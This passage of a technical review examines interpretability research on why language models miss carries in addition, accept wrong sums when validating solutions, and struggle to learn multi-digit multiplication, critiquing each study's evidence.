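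Zeroing the selected heads throughout the reasoning reduced accuracy from 65.63% to 0%, while zeroing the same number of random heads reduced it to 37.5%. In a stricter control, the researchers zeroed heads selected for their response to random activations, and accuracy fell to 12.5%. The test had only 32 problems, so this control differs from the main result by four correct answers. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from removing heads that are sensitive to any disturbance. Without the selected heads, the model also confused the example with the question and sometimes failed to write "The answer is", so the heads do more than arithmetic.

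The two studies found influential heads in different layers. Dura and colleagues' selected heads were mostly in the middle layers, with only 2–5% in the early ones, whereas five of the eight on Li and colleagues' list for Qwen2.5-7B are in layer 0. The studies differ in their models, tasks and questions. It takes many heads together to supply the benefit of a whole chain, while removing one early head can be enough to change a single token. Neither study patches a successful long chain into a failed one, which would help show where the correct name is lost.

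## Missed carries in addition and wrong sums accepted as right

People adding on paper start with the units column and work leftwards, because each column can send a carry to the next. Language models write numbers from left to right, so they have to produce the first digit of an answer before the others, even when it depends on a carry from the last column, as in 147 + 255 = 402. A model that wrote out its working could start with the units, but most researchers who study these errors ask for the answer alone, so the model has to work out the carry inside its layers.

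### Looking one digit ahead

Baeumel and colleagues express their lookahead hypothesis, that a model estimates each carry from the next column alone, in formulas. Number the columns from right to left, starting with 0 for the units. If t_i is the sum of the digits in column i and c_i is the carry into it, correct addition follows these rules:

T_i = t_i + c_i

answer digit i = T_i mod 10

c_(i+1) = ⌊T_i / 10⌋

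Here "mod 10" keeps the last digit, and the brackets mean rounding down. Each carry depends on the one before it, so the first digit can depend on every column. Under the lookahead hypothesis, the model replaces the true carry with one of two estimates:

estimated c_i = ⌊t_(i−1) / 10⌋ or ⌊(t_(i−1) + c_max) / 10⌋

The lower estimate assumes that no carry arrives from further right, and the higher one assumes the largest possible carry, c_max, which is 1 when adding two numbers and 3 when adding four. If the two estimates agree, the carry is certain. If they differ, the model picks one at random with equal probability.

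In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13. The two estimates of the carry are ⌊13/10⌋ = 1 and ⌊14/10⌋ = 1, so the first digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which is correct because the answer is 440. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9. The estimates are ⌊9/10⌋ = 0 and ⌊10/10⌋ = 1, so the model is equally likely to start its answer with 3 or 4.

The idea came from linear probes that the researchers trained on the residual stream at the point where the model generates the first digit. In Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, which write one digit per token, the probes recovered the hundreds digit of the answer accurately and the tens digit less well. They got the units digit right less than 24% of the time at every layer, compared with 10% for guessing. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the models don't use the units column at this point. But the first digit of 147 + 255 depends on the units column only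 through whether 7 + 5 is at least 10, so a model can generate it without representing the final 2. A probe for whether the units column produces a carry would have been a better test.

The evidence from the models' answers is stronger. The researchers wrote 100 sums for each of five carry situations and checked the first digit:

| Situation | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 100% |
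| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens digits produce a carry themselves | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens digits make 9, and the units carry | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77% | 81% |
| Tens digits make 9, and nothing carries | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71% | 86% |

The errors are concentrated where the hypothesis predicts, in sums that look no harder than the others. But in the last two rows, both models did much better than the 50% expected from a coin toss. A general preference for carrying, or for not carrying, couldn't explain this, because it would improve one row at the expense of the other. The models must therefore get some information from the units column, so their lookahead beyond the tens seems to be unreliable rather than absent.

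### Checking the predicted accuracy

Baeumel and colleagues also predict how often the first digit should be right. Two digits can add to any of 19 totals, from 0 to 18, and only a total of 9 leaves the carry undecided. Counting that case as right half the time gives (18 + 0.5) / 19 = 97.4%. On 5,000 sums, Gemma scored 97.12% and Mistral 94.60%, which the paper describes as an almost exact match.

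However, this calculation treats all 19 totals as equally likely. Only one pair of digits adds up to 0, but 10 of the 100 possible pairs add up to 9. If every digit is equally common, the prediction becomes:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%

Gemma scores about two points above this figure and Mistral slightly below it. With one worked example in the prompt, the models reached 98.04% and 97.46%. In a later abstract, Baeumel and colleagues call the heuristic an upper bound on performance, but three of these four scores are above the corrected prediction.

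Weighting the rates in the table by how often each situation occurs gives an expected score of about 97.8% for Gemma, close to its actual score, and 97.4% for Mistral, which scored only 94.60%. About half of Mistral's errors therefore seem to come from sums that the five sets don't represent well.

When four numbers are added, the units column can carry up to 3, so the tens digits alone don't determine the carry into the hundreds if their total ends in 7, 8 or 9. The paper predicts 87.8% accuracy by treating all tens totals as equally likely. If the digits are uniformly distributed instead, the carry is undetermined in 30% of sums, and the predicted accuracy falls to 85%. Without a worked example, Baeumel and colleagues measured accuracies of 83.4% for Gemma and 79.2% for Mistral.

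This agreement depends on the coin toss, which is a poor way to predict carries when adding four numbers. If the tens total ends in 9, any carry from the units increases the carry into the hundreds by one, and four random units digits produce a carry about 93% of the time. A model that used only one column of lookahead but always predicted the likelier carry would get about 95% of the hundreds digits right. Short lookahead alone therefore can't explain most of the errors on four-number sums. The models must also be predicting carries poorly or adding the columns incorrectly.

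The gap is much larger for longer lists. With eight numbers and no worked example, the corrected prediction is 65%, but Gemma scored 15.8% and Mistral 43.6%. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge this shortfall for sums of 8 to 11 numbers and suspect that such sums are rare in training data.

Llama-3-8B writes up to three digits in one token, and it got the first digit right in 99–100% of the sums in all five sets. The researchers then gave it six-digit sums, which take two tokens to write. In 111,382 + 111,634, a carry from the tens column passes through the hundreds and changes the first token. Accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply in such sums, so Llama-3 seems to have a similar weakness when a carry crosses from one token to the next. Baeumel and colleagues later extended their conclusion to models of different sizes.

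### Other explanations for missed carries

These results predict which sums will fail but don't identify the components responsible. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, used causal analysis to look for them. They found a few attention heads in the middle layers that control carries, each handling carries of a different length. They attribute errors on long sums to these heads not attending to the whole number. By intervening on Mistral-7B as it ran, they raised its accuracy on 20-digit sums from 2% to 38%. Heads that handle longer carries would also explain why Mistral was right more than half the time when the tens digits added up to 9.

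In *The Shape of Addition* (2026), Wen, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it. They call this quantity the carry potential:

carry potential = t_(i−1) / 10 + t_(i−2) / 100 + …

Rounding the potential down gives the true carry. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 293, the potential is 1.3 + 0.10 = 1.40, which is safely above 1. For 147 + 255, it is only 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02. If the model's estimate of this potential contains random noise, the estimate can easily fall below 1, and the model will miss the carry.

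Wen and colleagues studied Qwen3-4B as it added three 10-digit numbers. When they plotted the final-layer vectors in two dimensions, the vectors for wrong digits tended to lie between the clusters for neighbouring digits. They could also train probes to read both the correct digit and the model's wrong digit from the same vector. These results fit the rounding account but don't establish that noise in the potential causes the errors.

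The two accounts make different predictions for sums such as 142 + 261 = 403, in which the tens digits add up to exactly 10. Looking ahead one column is enough to determine this carry. But the carry potential is 1.03, so the rounding account predicts that 142 + 261 is almost as risky as 147 + 255. Baeumel and colleagues tested a set of sums whose tens digits carry by themselves. If the digits are random, about a fifth of these sums should have tens digits that add up to exactly 10. Mistral made no first-digit errors in this set and Gemma made one, which favours the lookahead account for these two models. Qwen3-4B may work differently, especially on longer sums.

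### A bag of heuristics

A model that writes 402 as a single token doesn't commit to the 4 first, but it must still pick the right number from hundreds of candidates. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J do this. They used short prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300 and answers that fit in one token.

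Their account of Llama-3-8B has three steps:

1. The first MLP layer adds information about each number. For example, one neuron responds to numbers above 100, and another to numbers ending in 8.
2. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position. Addition needed six heads, while multiplication needed 20.
3. MLP neurons in the second half of the network respond to numerical patterns, and many of them raise the logits of answers that fit.

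A neuron in layer 31 responds when the total is between about 240 and 270, and promotes tokens such as "254" and "255". A neuron in layer 17 responds to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Both should respond to 112 + 142 = 254, as should many other neurons. No single neuron has to calculate the answer, because their contributions overlap on the right token. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics.

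The circuit's faithfulness, based on the correct answer's logit instead of the margin, averaged 0.96 over the four arithmetic operations. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to keep faithfulness high. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to at least one heuristic, such as a range of values, a remainder or a pattern of digits.

Nikankin and colleagues ran two ablation experiments to test whether the heuristics matter. In the first, they set all the neurons for one heuristic to zero. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on prompts that fit the heuristic, and by less on prompts that didn't. In the second, they chose neurons for each prompt using only its numbers and correct answer. Ablating these neurons reduced accuracy much more than ablating the same number of neurons for heuristics that didn't apply. The heuristic labels therefore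 help predict which neurons the model uses for a particular sum, which is stronger evidence that the heuristics matter than plausible descriptions of the neurons would be.

### What the heuristics explain about wrong answers

Nikankin and colleagues considered two ways the bag of heuristics could fail. A hard prompt might match too few neurons, or the matching neurons might support the right answer too weakly. They compared 50 prompts that Llama-3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it answered incorrectly. The failed prompts matched more neurons on average, so a shortage of heuristics didn't explain the errors. However, the neurons' total contribution to the correct answer's logit was slightly lower on the failed prompts, and the researchers conclude that this weak support is the main reason for the errors.

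That conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports. The difference was slight, and the test measured the neurons' support only for the correct answer. Their support for the strongest wrong answer matters just as much, because a neuron that responds to totals between 240 and 270 will also support many incorrect answers in that range. The mix of operations could matter too. Llama-3-8B gets 3% of additions wrong but 16% of multiplications, so a random sample of errors may contain a larger share of multiplications than a sample of correct answers.

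The faithfulness score provides little evidence about errors either, because the researchers built and tested the circuit on prompts that the model answered correctly. Circuits for the name task also scored well on faithfulness but reproduced few of GPT-2 small's mistakes. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) looks for neurons that Llama models share across sums written in symbols, words and code, and it also selects them from correct answers. It examines some cases where a model succeeds in one format and fails in another, but leaves a broader study of failures to future work.

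The bag of heuristics therefore explains the model's right answers much better than its wrong ones. Users can't tell from it which sums to distrust, and the published analysis doesn't reproduce any particular wrong answer.

### Whether both accounts can be right

The lookahead hypothesis and the bag of heuristics could both be true, because the first is about which information affects a digit and the second is about how neurons turn information into an answer. A neuron that responds when two tens digits add up to at least 10, and makes the next higher hundreds digit more likely, would be a heuristic that implements one-digit lookahead. If no neuron responded reliably when the tens digits add up to 9 and the units carry, the model would fail on 147 + 255.

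Nobody has yet shown that the errors arise this way. The main lookahead results come from models that write one digit per token. Nikankin and colleagues studied only models that combine several digits in a token, and they warn that models with single-digit tokens might work differently. Llama-3-8B appears in both studies, but it showed the carry problem only on six-digit sums, which Nikankin and colleagues didn't cover.

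Researchers could test the combination by looking for heuristic neurons in Gemma or Mistral at the point where the model chooses the first digit. Neurons that detect a tens total of 10 or more should be common, while neurons that combine a tens total of 9 with the units column should be rare or weak. Strengthening any neurons that do combine them should then correct the model's answers to sums such as 147 + 255 without changing its answer to 147 + 293.

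### Four failures behind one score

Both accounts concern models that have already learned to add numbers of the length tested. When a model meets longer numbers than it saw in training, several other things can go wrong. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, separated them in transformers with only one or two layers. ("OOD" stands for out of distribution, meaning inputs unlike the training data.)

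The models learned from all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written with leading zeros, as in 49 + 07 = 056. This training set contains every combination of two digits and an incoming carry. A model that fails on three-digit sums therefore can't be missing one of the basic rules for adding a column. Shintani found four problems, each of which became visible once extra training had reduced the one before it:

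| Problem | Extra training that helped | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Layout: the model fails on familiar sums written with more zeros | The same sums in the longer format | 0.08% → 44.3% |
| Carry flag: the hundreds digit shows only whether a carry arrived | Sums that target this confusion | 0–0.7% → 2.5–4.5% |
| Recombination: the first digits are right but the last ones are wrong | Last digits taught together with the correct first digits | 31–42% → 54–70% |
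| Tens digit: too low without a carry into the hundreds, too high with one | Sums that target the direction of the error | 66.4% → 82.2% |

The layout problem shows that a single score can be misleading. One model got 92% of two-digit sums right, but almost none when each number was given an extra leading zero, as in 049 + 007 instead of 49 + 07, which shifted the digits to new positions.

The carry flag arises naturally from the training data. The sum of two two-digit numbers is at most 198, so the hundreds digit is 0 or 1, and it is 1 exactly when the tens column carries. A model can learn "write 1 if there is a carry" without learning to add hundreds. On three-digit sums, Shintani's models scored this flag digit above the true hundreds digit by an average of 99 to 288 logits, depending on the test. Training on the targeted sums made the true digit score higher, but adding the same amount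 of ordinary data didn't.

Few answers became fully correct at this stage, because the repair exposed errors in the remaining digits. On sums with no carry into the hundreds, the model now got the first two digits right 68.9% of the time, up from 0.02%. When it did, it got both remaining digits right only 4.8% of the time. Reporting only the share of fully correct answers, 3.3%, would have hidden most of the improvement in the first two digits.

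To test recombination, Shintani compared several training sets of equal size. Extra training on the first digits barely helped, and extra training on the last digits helped somewhat. Training on the last digits in the context of the correct first digits worked best on every type of three-digit sum. The ranking was the same in a larger model. Of that model's remaining errors with correct first digits, 95–97% involved only the tens digit.

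The table doesn't follow one model from start to finish. The third comparison starts from a much higher accuracy than the second one reached, and the fourth uses the larger model. The repairs also change the training data rather than individual components, so they don't show which heads or neurons are responsible. But the matched controls are good evidence that the problems differ, since a repair for one did little for the next. A drop in accuracy on longer sums may therefore need several explanations.

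### Long sums in the frontier models of 2025

In the Google study *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in the errors of much larger models. They asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (all from 2025 and since superseded), to add two random numbers and write only the answer. They used 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer, and most models made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it usually calculated the sum with a short Python script and did much better. Its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the result.

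Two kinds of error explained 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In a close carry error, the model carries when a column totals 9 or fails to carry when it totals 10. In a misalignment error, it adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways, so it might start to add 5,555,550 and 123,456 instead of 555,555 and 123,456. Claude made mostly close carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made mostly misalignment errors.

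Misalignment seems to depend partly on how a model divides numbers into tokens. GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, so a number whose length isn't a multiple of three ends in a shorter token, and the model was less accurate on these numbers. But models that appear to use one token per digit made more misalignment errors overall, so uneven tokens can't be the only cause. Imprecise attention may also contribute. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes that when a task contains many similar tokens, models fail to direct their attention precisely. Long numbers contain many similar tokens because they repeat the same ten digits.

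Close carry errors mostly behaved like independent accidents. If a model fails at each close carry with probability p, its chance of getting through n of them is:

P(no close carry error) = (1 − p)^n

About a fifth of columns in a random sum are close carries, so a 75-digit sum has about 15. Bie and colleagues took problems with exactly 15 close carries and recorded how many of those carries each model got right before its first mistake. The results often matched the formula closely, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several other models made fewer errors at the last close carry than the formula predicted.

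The model could produce this pattern without behaving randomly. A fixed rule that depends on digits further to the right would also produce errors that look independent when the numbers are random. The results also don't settle whether short lookahead or imprecise rounding causes the errors. When the digits in a column add up to 9 and a carry arrives from the right, the column totals 10, and the lookahead hypothesis predicts errors where the model misses that carry. But 4 + 6 also totals 10 without an incoming carry, and only the rounding account predicts errors there. Bie and colleagues count both as close carries. Counting the two cases separately would be an easy test, because it needs only the models' answers.

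### Why a model accepts 5 + 8 = 16

A model that gets a sum wrong could still catch the mistake when checking the answer. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, studied why small models often don't. Their prompts contained a short word problem and a solution, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and the model had to say whether the reasoning was valid. All the sums added two single-digit numbers with a total between 10 and 19.

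The researchers tested each model on pairs of prompts, one with an error and one without, and counted a pair as correct only if the model judged both properly. The error could be in the equation alone, or the same wrong number could appear in both the equation and the conclusion, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples":

| Model | Error in the equation only | Same error in both places |
|---|---|---|
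| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5% | 41.0% |

When the researchers cut off the prompt after "5 + 8 =", all four models gave the right total every time, so an inability to add doesn't explain their failures. Bertolazzi and colleagues propose that the models check only whether the two stated numbers match, not whether either is correct. They would then catch an error in one number but accept the same error in both.

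To find the components involved, the researchers used gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection and kept the most influential ones. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, 245 connections were enough to reproduce the model's preference between "valid" and "invalid" when the error was in the equation, and 53 when it was in the conclusion. Most of the important connections were in the middle layers, at the number in the conclusion. Some attention heads there, which the researchers call consistency heads, attended strongly from each digit of that number to the matching digit in the equation.

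The researchers then took prompts with the same error in both places and replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads with patterns from prompts where only the equation was wrong. This made Qwen-2.5-1.5B reject many more of the wrong solutions, while changing six other heads had much less effect. The other three models also improved. This is good evidence that the heads can control whether a model accepts a solution, but the researchers multiplied the new patterns by between 3.1 and 3.4, so the heads received a stronger signal than normal.

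The models may compare the stated numbers instead of using the correct total because they compute the total too late. The circuits that compute the sum were mostly in the later layers, and in Qwen-2.5-1.5B a linear probe could read the correct total only there. An attention head in layer 12 can read only what earlier tokens contained by layer 12, so if the model computes a total of 13 in layer 22, the consistency heads can't use it. The same kind of delay may also affect two-step factual questions.

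Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this by making the result available earlier. In "5 + 8 = 16", the later layers at the digit 1 already predict 3 as the next digit. They took the residual stream from layer 22 at that position and added it to layer 1 at the next position, where the prompt contains the wrong digit, 6. Qwen-2.5-1.5B's accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, and its accuracy on errors in the equation alone didn't fall much. Qwen-2.5-Math and Phi-3 also improved substantially, while Llama-3.2 gained less.

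This is much better evidence than the difference in layers alone, because supplying the supposedly late information repaired the failure. The reverse test would strengthen it further. If a vector that predicts a wrong digit is added to a correct solution, the model should reject that solution. If the model still accepts it, the vector in the original experiment might have helped in some way other than by supplying the correct total.

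The probe results also don't fully fit the timing explanation. Phi-3, the best of the four models at catching repeated errors, had some information about the correct total in its middle layers, as the explanation would predict. But the researchers also report moderate probe accuracy in the middle layers of Qwen-2.5-Math, which caught the fewest repeated errors. Having the total early may not be enough if the consistency heads don't use it.

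These experiments used sums that the models could already do perfectly, so they don't show what would happen with a sum the model may get wrong, such as 147 + 255. If a model answers 302 instead of 402 because it misses the carry into the hundreds, it may miss the same carry when checking. Making that result available earlier would then make the model more likely to accept 302.

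## Multi-digit multiplication

The failed sums above came from models that had learned to add but mishandled certain carries. Models can fail at multiplication for the more basic reason that they never learned the mechanism it requires. Researchers then have to work out what is missing rather than find a faulty component.

Long multiplication gives an idea of what that mechanism must do. In 123 × 457 = 56,211, each column collects several products of single digits and a carry:

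| Column | Digit products | Sum | Carry in | Running sum | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 3×7 | 21 | 0 | 21 | 1 |
| Tens | 3×5, 2×7 | 29 | 2 | 31 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 3×4, 2×5, 1×7 | 29 | 3 | 32 | 2 |
| Thousands | 2×4, 1×5 | 13 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| Ten thousands | 1×4 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write the running sum of column k as follows. The digits a_i and b_j are numbered from the right, starting with 0, and r_k is the carry out of column k:

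s_k = sum of all a_i × b_j with i + j = k

running sum ĉ_k = s_k + r_(k−1)

The hundreds digit depends directly on three products, and through the carry on the three products from the lower columns. Without the 2 carried from the units, the tens column would total 29 instead of 31 and carry only 2, so the hundreds digit would be 1 instead of 2. In a product of two four-digit numbers, the thousands digit depends on 10 of the 16 digit products. The running sum combines these products into one number. As in addition, its last digit goes into the answer and its other digits are the carry.

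### One network, two kinds of training

Bai and colleagues trained two small transformers from scratch, each with two layers of four attention heads, on the same 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. Both models read and wrote numbers with the units digit first, so they wrote each digit of the product after the lower digits that carry into it.

One model learned from questions and answers alone. The other learned by the method in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024), which starts with worked steps and gradually removes them. For 12 × 34, the training text at first includes the partial products 48 and 360 before the answer, 408. Bai and colleagues removed eight more tokens from the start of the working with each pass through the data, until the model had to answer directly.

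The second model got every test problem right. The first got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole answers, and it was no better after 60 passes through the data. A model with 12 layers and eight heads per layer, trained in the same ordinary way, also stayed at about 1%. The successful model had only two layers, so the failures can't be due to the networks being too small to hold a working procedure.

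### How the successful model finds its products

The successful model seems to split the work between its layers. In the first layer, each head attends mainly to one digit from each number and writes information about that pair into the residual stream at the current token, so different tokens store different pairs. To produce an answer digit, second-layer heads attend to the tokens that store the pairs needed for that digit.

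For the hundreds digit, these pairs include a_2 and b_0, a_1 and b_1, and a_0 and b_2. The model stores the first pair at the token for b_0 and the other two at the token for b_2. The token for the answer's units digit holds two of the pairs that contribute to the carry. Bai and colleagues describe the resulting attention pattern as a tree.

A head that gives a share α of its attention to one digit and the rest to the other writes approximately:

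output = α × (vector for a_i) + (1 − α) × (vector for b_j)

The set of all such outputs is a Minkowski sum, which contains every sum of one vector from each of two sets. Bai and colleagues say that heads represent partial products this way. The output only identifies which two digits to multiply, and a later part of the network still has to compute their product.

The model represents digits as combinations of waves that repeat every ten, five or two digits. The last separates even digits from odd ones. Plotted in three dimensions, the final vectors for the ten digits form a prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. Six wave terms, including a constant, explained 99% of the variation in the final layer and 84% in the token vectors. Six adjustable terms would explain about 56% of the variation in ten random numbers, so the 84% figure is weaker evidence than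 it would be if the chance level were near zero.

The failing model's final vectors had no visible pattern of this kind. Linear probes placed in the last layer, between its attention heads and its MLP, also predicted the running sum much less accurately in the failing model than in the successful one. The researchers also changed one input digit at a time and measured how the logits for each answer digit moved. In the successful model, changing a lower input digit moved the logits for the middle answer digits that depend on it. Many of these effects were missing in the failing model.

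These comparisons describe the failure better than they explain it. Any model that multiplies correctly must respond to the right input digits, so the last result is partly just another sign that one model succeeds. Bai and colleagues also didn't ablate the heads in the tree or patch their outputs, so the attention patterns only suggest the route the model uses.

### Where ordinary training stalls

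Training follows gradients to lower a network's loss, which measures how little probability the network gave the correct tokens. Bai and colleagues tracked the loss and gradients for each answer digit. In the ordinary model, the loss on the units, tens and leading digits quickly fell almost to zero, and their gradients shrank too. The hundreds digit followed later. The loss on the four digits from the thousands to the millions plateaued at a high level, even though these digits by then accounted for nearly all the remaining gradient. The 12-layer model stalled on the same digits.

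The number of products a digit depends on isn't enough to predict its difficulty. The leading digit depends on all 16 products through the carries, yet the model learned it early. A rough estimate is usually enough for this digit. For example, 8331 × 5015 is a little over 40 million, so its leading digit is 4. Estimating doesn't work for the middle digits, because a small error in the total changes them.

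Bai and colleagues conclude that the model is stuck in a local optimum, a state that no small adjustment improves. The model did better than guessing on the middle digits, though they say it never learns them. If the other four digits were always right, an overall digit accuracy of 81% would mean that the middle ones were right about 62% of the time. The model had learned something about the middle digits, but much less than the full calculation.

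### Adding the running sum to the training objective

To test their diagnosis, Bai and colleagues gave a two-layer model an extra target during ordinary training. At each answer digit, a simple linear regression had to predict the running sum from the output of each of two second-layer heads. The training objective became:

total loss = next-token loss + λ × mean squared error in the running sums

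Here λ sets the weight of the extra target. Training included no worked steps, but the model's accuracy rose to 99%. It learned the outer digits first, then the inner ones, ending with the hundred-thousands digit. Its attention formed a similar tree, and one head also attended to all the necessary digits at once.

This is stronger evidence than the comparison of finished models, because the researchers predicted what was missing and supplied it. For the hundreds digit of 123 × 457, the ordinary training target is 2. The extra target is 32, which also includes the carry, 3. With this extra target, training could bring the same small network to a solution it had not reached before.

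The experiment doesn't show that only the running sum would have helped. A control could have used another intermediate target, such as each column's sum without the carry. If that worked equally well, the model might have needed help finding the digit pairs more than it needed help with carries.

Another small model's failure suggests that adding up the partial products is difficult in itself. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) trained a model with about 10.6 million parameters to write out partial products before answering. The model scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication, although it could add two numbers almost perfectly. In the solutions the study examined, it got the partial products right but failed when it had to add as many as nine of them in one step.

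### Ordinary training that succeeds

Deng and colleagues list three models trained to answer directly, with 100 million, 500 million and 2 billion parameters, that got 80%, 90% and 95% of four-digit products right. This evidence doesn't support the broad claim in UChicago Data Science Institute's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?* that an ordinary model stays stuck no matter how large it is or how long it trains.

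Changing the format of the training examples can help even more. Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, trained a model the size of GPT-2 small on 300,000 products of numbers with one to five digits, without worked steps. When they wrote the answers with the units digit first, the model got 28% of four-digit products right. When they also padded every number with zeros to the same length, it got 100% right, probably because short and long problems then had the same layout.

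Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, also found that easy training problems helped. A deeper model that wrote the units digit first scored 8.7% on five-digit products, but 99.9% when its training included more problems in which one number had a single non-zero digit. Such problems let a model learn the digit products and carries before it has to combine several rows, so they may partly replace the removed steps.

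Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, changed only the spacing between digits. Their six-layer model learned from a million four-digit problems and wrote the most significant digit first. It got 1% of the answers right when the digits were adjacent and 89% when a space token separated them. Two more runs with spaces reached 80% and 78%, but the researchers ran the version without spaces only once.

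They suggest that the spaces give the model somewhere to store the carry. A transformer predicts each token from the vector at the previous token. If the previous token is a digit, its vector has to represent that digit and also prepare the next one, but a space has no digit to represent.

Activation patching supports part of this account. The researchers paired problems whose thousands columns nearly always had the same sum but different carries, 5 in one and 10 in the other. They then copied the vector at the space before the thousands digit from one problem to the other. Copying it after the third layer changed the digit to the one implied by the copied carry in 46% of cases, and copying it after the fifth layer did so in 84%. Because the column sums were matched, this test can't distinguish whether the vector holds the carry or the whole running sum. For some other columns, the model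 first assembled the carry at a neighbouring space.

Nobody has tested whether the spaces help by providing free positions, by adding computation or by making columns easier to align. The spaces also put the digits further apart, so distance in the text can't be the main obstacle.

### Multiplication on a grid

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the distant links come from writing the problem as a one-dimensional sequence. Wei's alternative puts binary numbers on a two-dimensional grid, where the cell in row i and column j starts with the product a_i × b_j. Two local rules then do the rest:

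1. Values outside the first column move diagonally, one row down and one column left.
2. Each cell in the first column keeps its remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the cell below.

For 3 × 3 (11 × 11 in binary), the first column starts as 1, 1, 0, 0. It becomes 1, 2, 1, 0, then 1, 0, 2, 0 and finally 1, 0, 0, 1, which is 9 in binary. Every change depends only on neighbouring cells.

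Wei trained a neural cellular automaton, a small network that repeatedly applies the same rule to every cell. It had 321 parameters and was trained only on numbers of two to six bits. It was correct on every test, including 50 pairs of 4,096-bit numbers, which took 4,106 steps each.

The grid makes the task easier in ways besides its shape. It already contains every digit product, so the network doesn't have to find the pairs that Bai and colleagues' model collects through attention. Training also supplied the correct next state of the grid for random intermediate states, which helps at least as much as the running-sum target. Training a model on the grid with only the final answers would test the layout more fairly.

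Five other networks, including three transformers, used the same layout but failed on longer numbers. Wei reports that all five predicted single steps perfectly and failed only when they had to repeat them. The comparison needs checking, because this can't be true of the simplest network, which processes each cell in isolation even though a cell's next value depends on its neighbours.

The two papers agree on more than Wei's title suggests. Wei accepts that long-range dependencies exist when a transformer reads the numbers as a sequence, and Bai and colleagues don't deny that long multiplication consists of small steps. On the grid, a low bit can still change the highest one, but its effect travels through thousands of local steps, and Wei doesn't count this as a long-range dependency.

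Bai and colleagues disagree with Wei about the cause of the failure. They attribute it to the difficulty of learning long-range links, while Wei attributes it to a mismatch between the task and the way the model represents and processes it. Wei is right that distance depends on the layout, as the result with spaces supports. But a middle digit depends on many products in any layout, and a network that answers directly has only a few layers in which to combine them. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves a related limit for simplified transformers whose heads each attend to a single token. Special ways of marking positions can help with addition, but they can't remove the difficulty of producing a middle digit directly.

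Wei also disagrees with Bai and colleagues about the remedy. Four-digit multiplication doesn't require a new layout, since Bai and colleagues reached 99–100% with an ordinary sequence. Wei has better evidence on longer numbers, because Bai and colleagues tested only the length they trained on. But *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) also used sequences, and it reports nearly perfect accuracy on products of numbers with up to 15 digits, within the range of lengths used in training. Its models reused their layers and had position markers suited to numbers.

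### Wrong products from pretrained models

Larger language models have also struggled with multiplication. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) tested models from four families and found that accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, often nearly to zero when both had more than five digits. The best recent models do far better. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 attempts right when multiplying numbers of up to nine digits.

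Some errors by smaller pretrained models don't look like missed carries. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five open models on 16,991 products, and the models got between 25% and 61% right. The rounding account of addition errors fitted Qwen3.5-2B's two-digit products worse than a constant error rate did. When this model got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote still had the correct parity 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. In its longest answers, wrong digits in the leading columns were mostly off by one.

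The wave representation may explain the tens-digit errors. If Qwen3.5-2B represents digits as Bai and colleagues' model does, it could keep the signal that separates even from odd while losing the digit's place on the pentagon. Bolton and colleagues propose patching experiments to look for such a signal but haven't run them. The error pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models they tested, so this explanation can't account for wrong products in general.

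## Two-step factual questions

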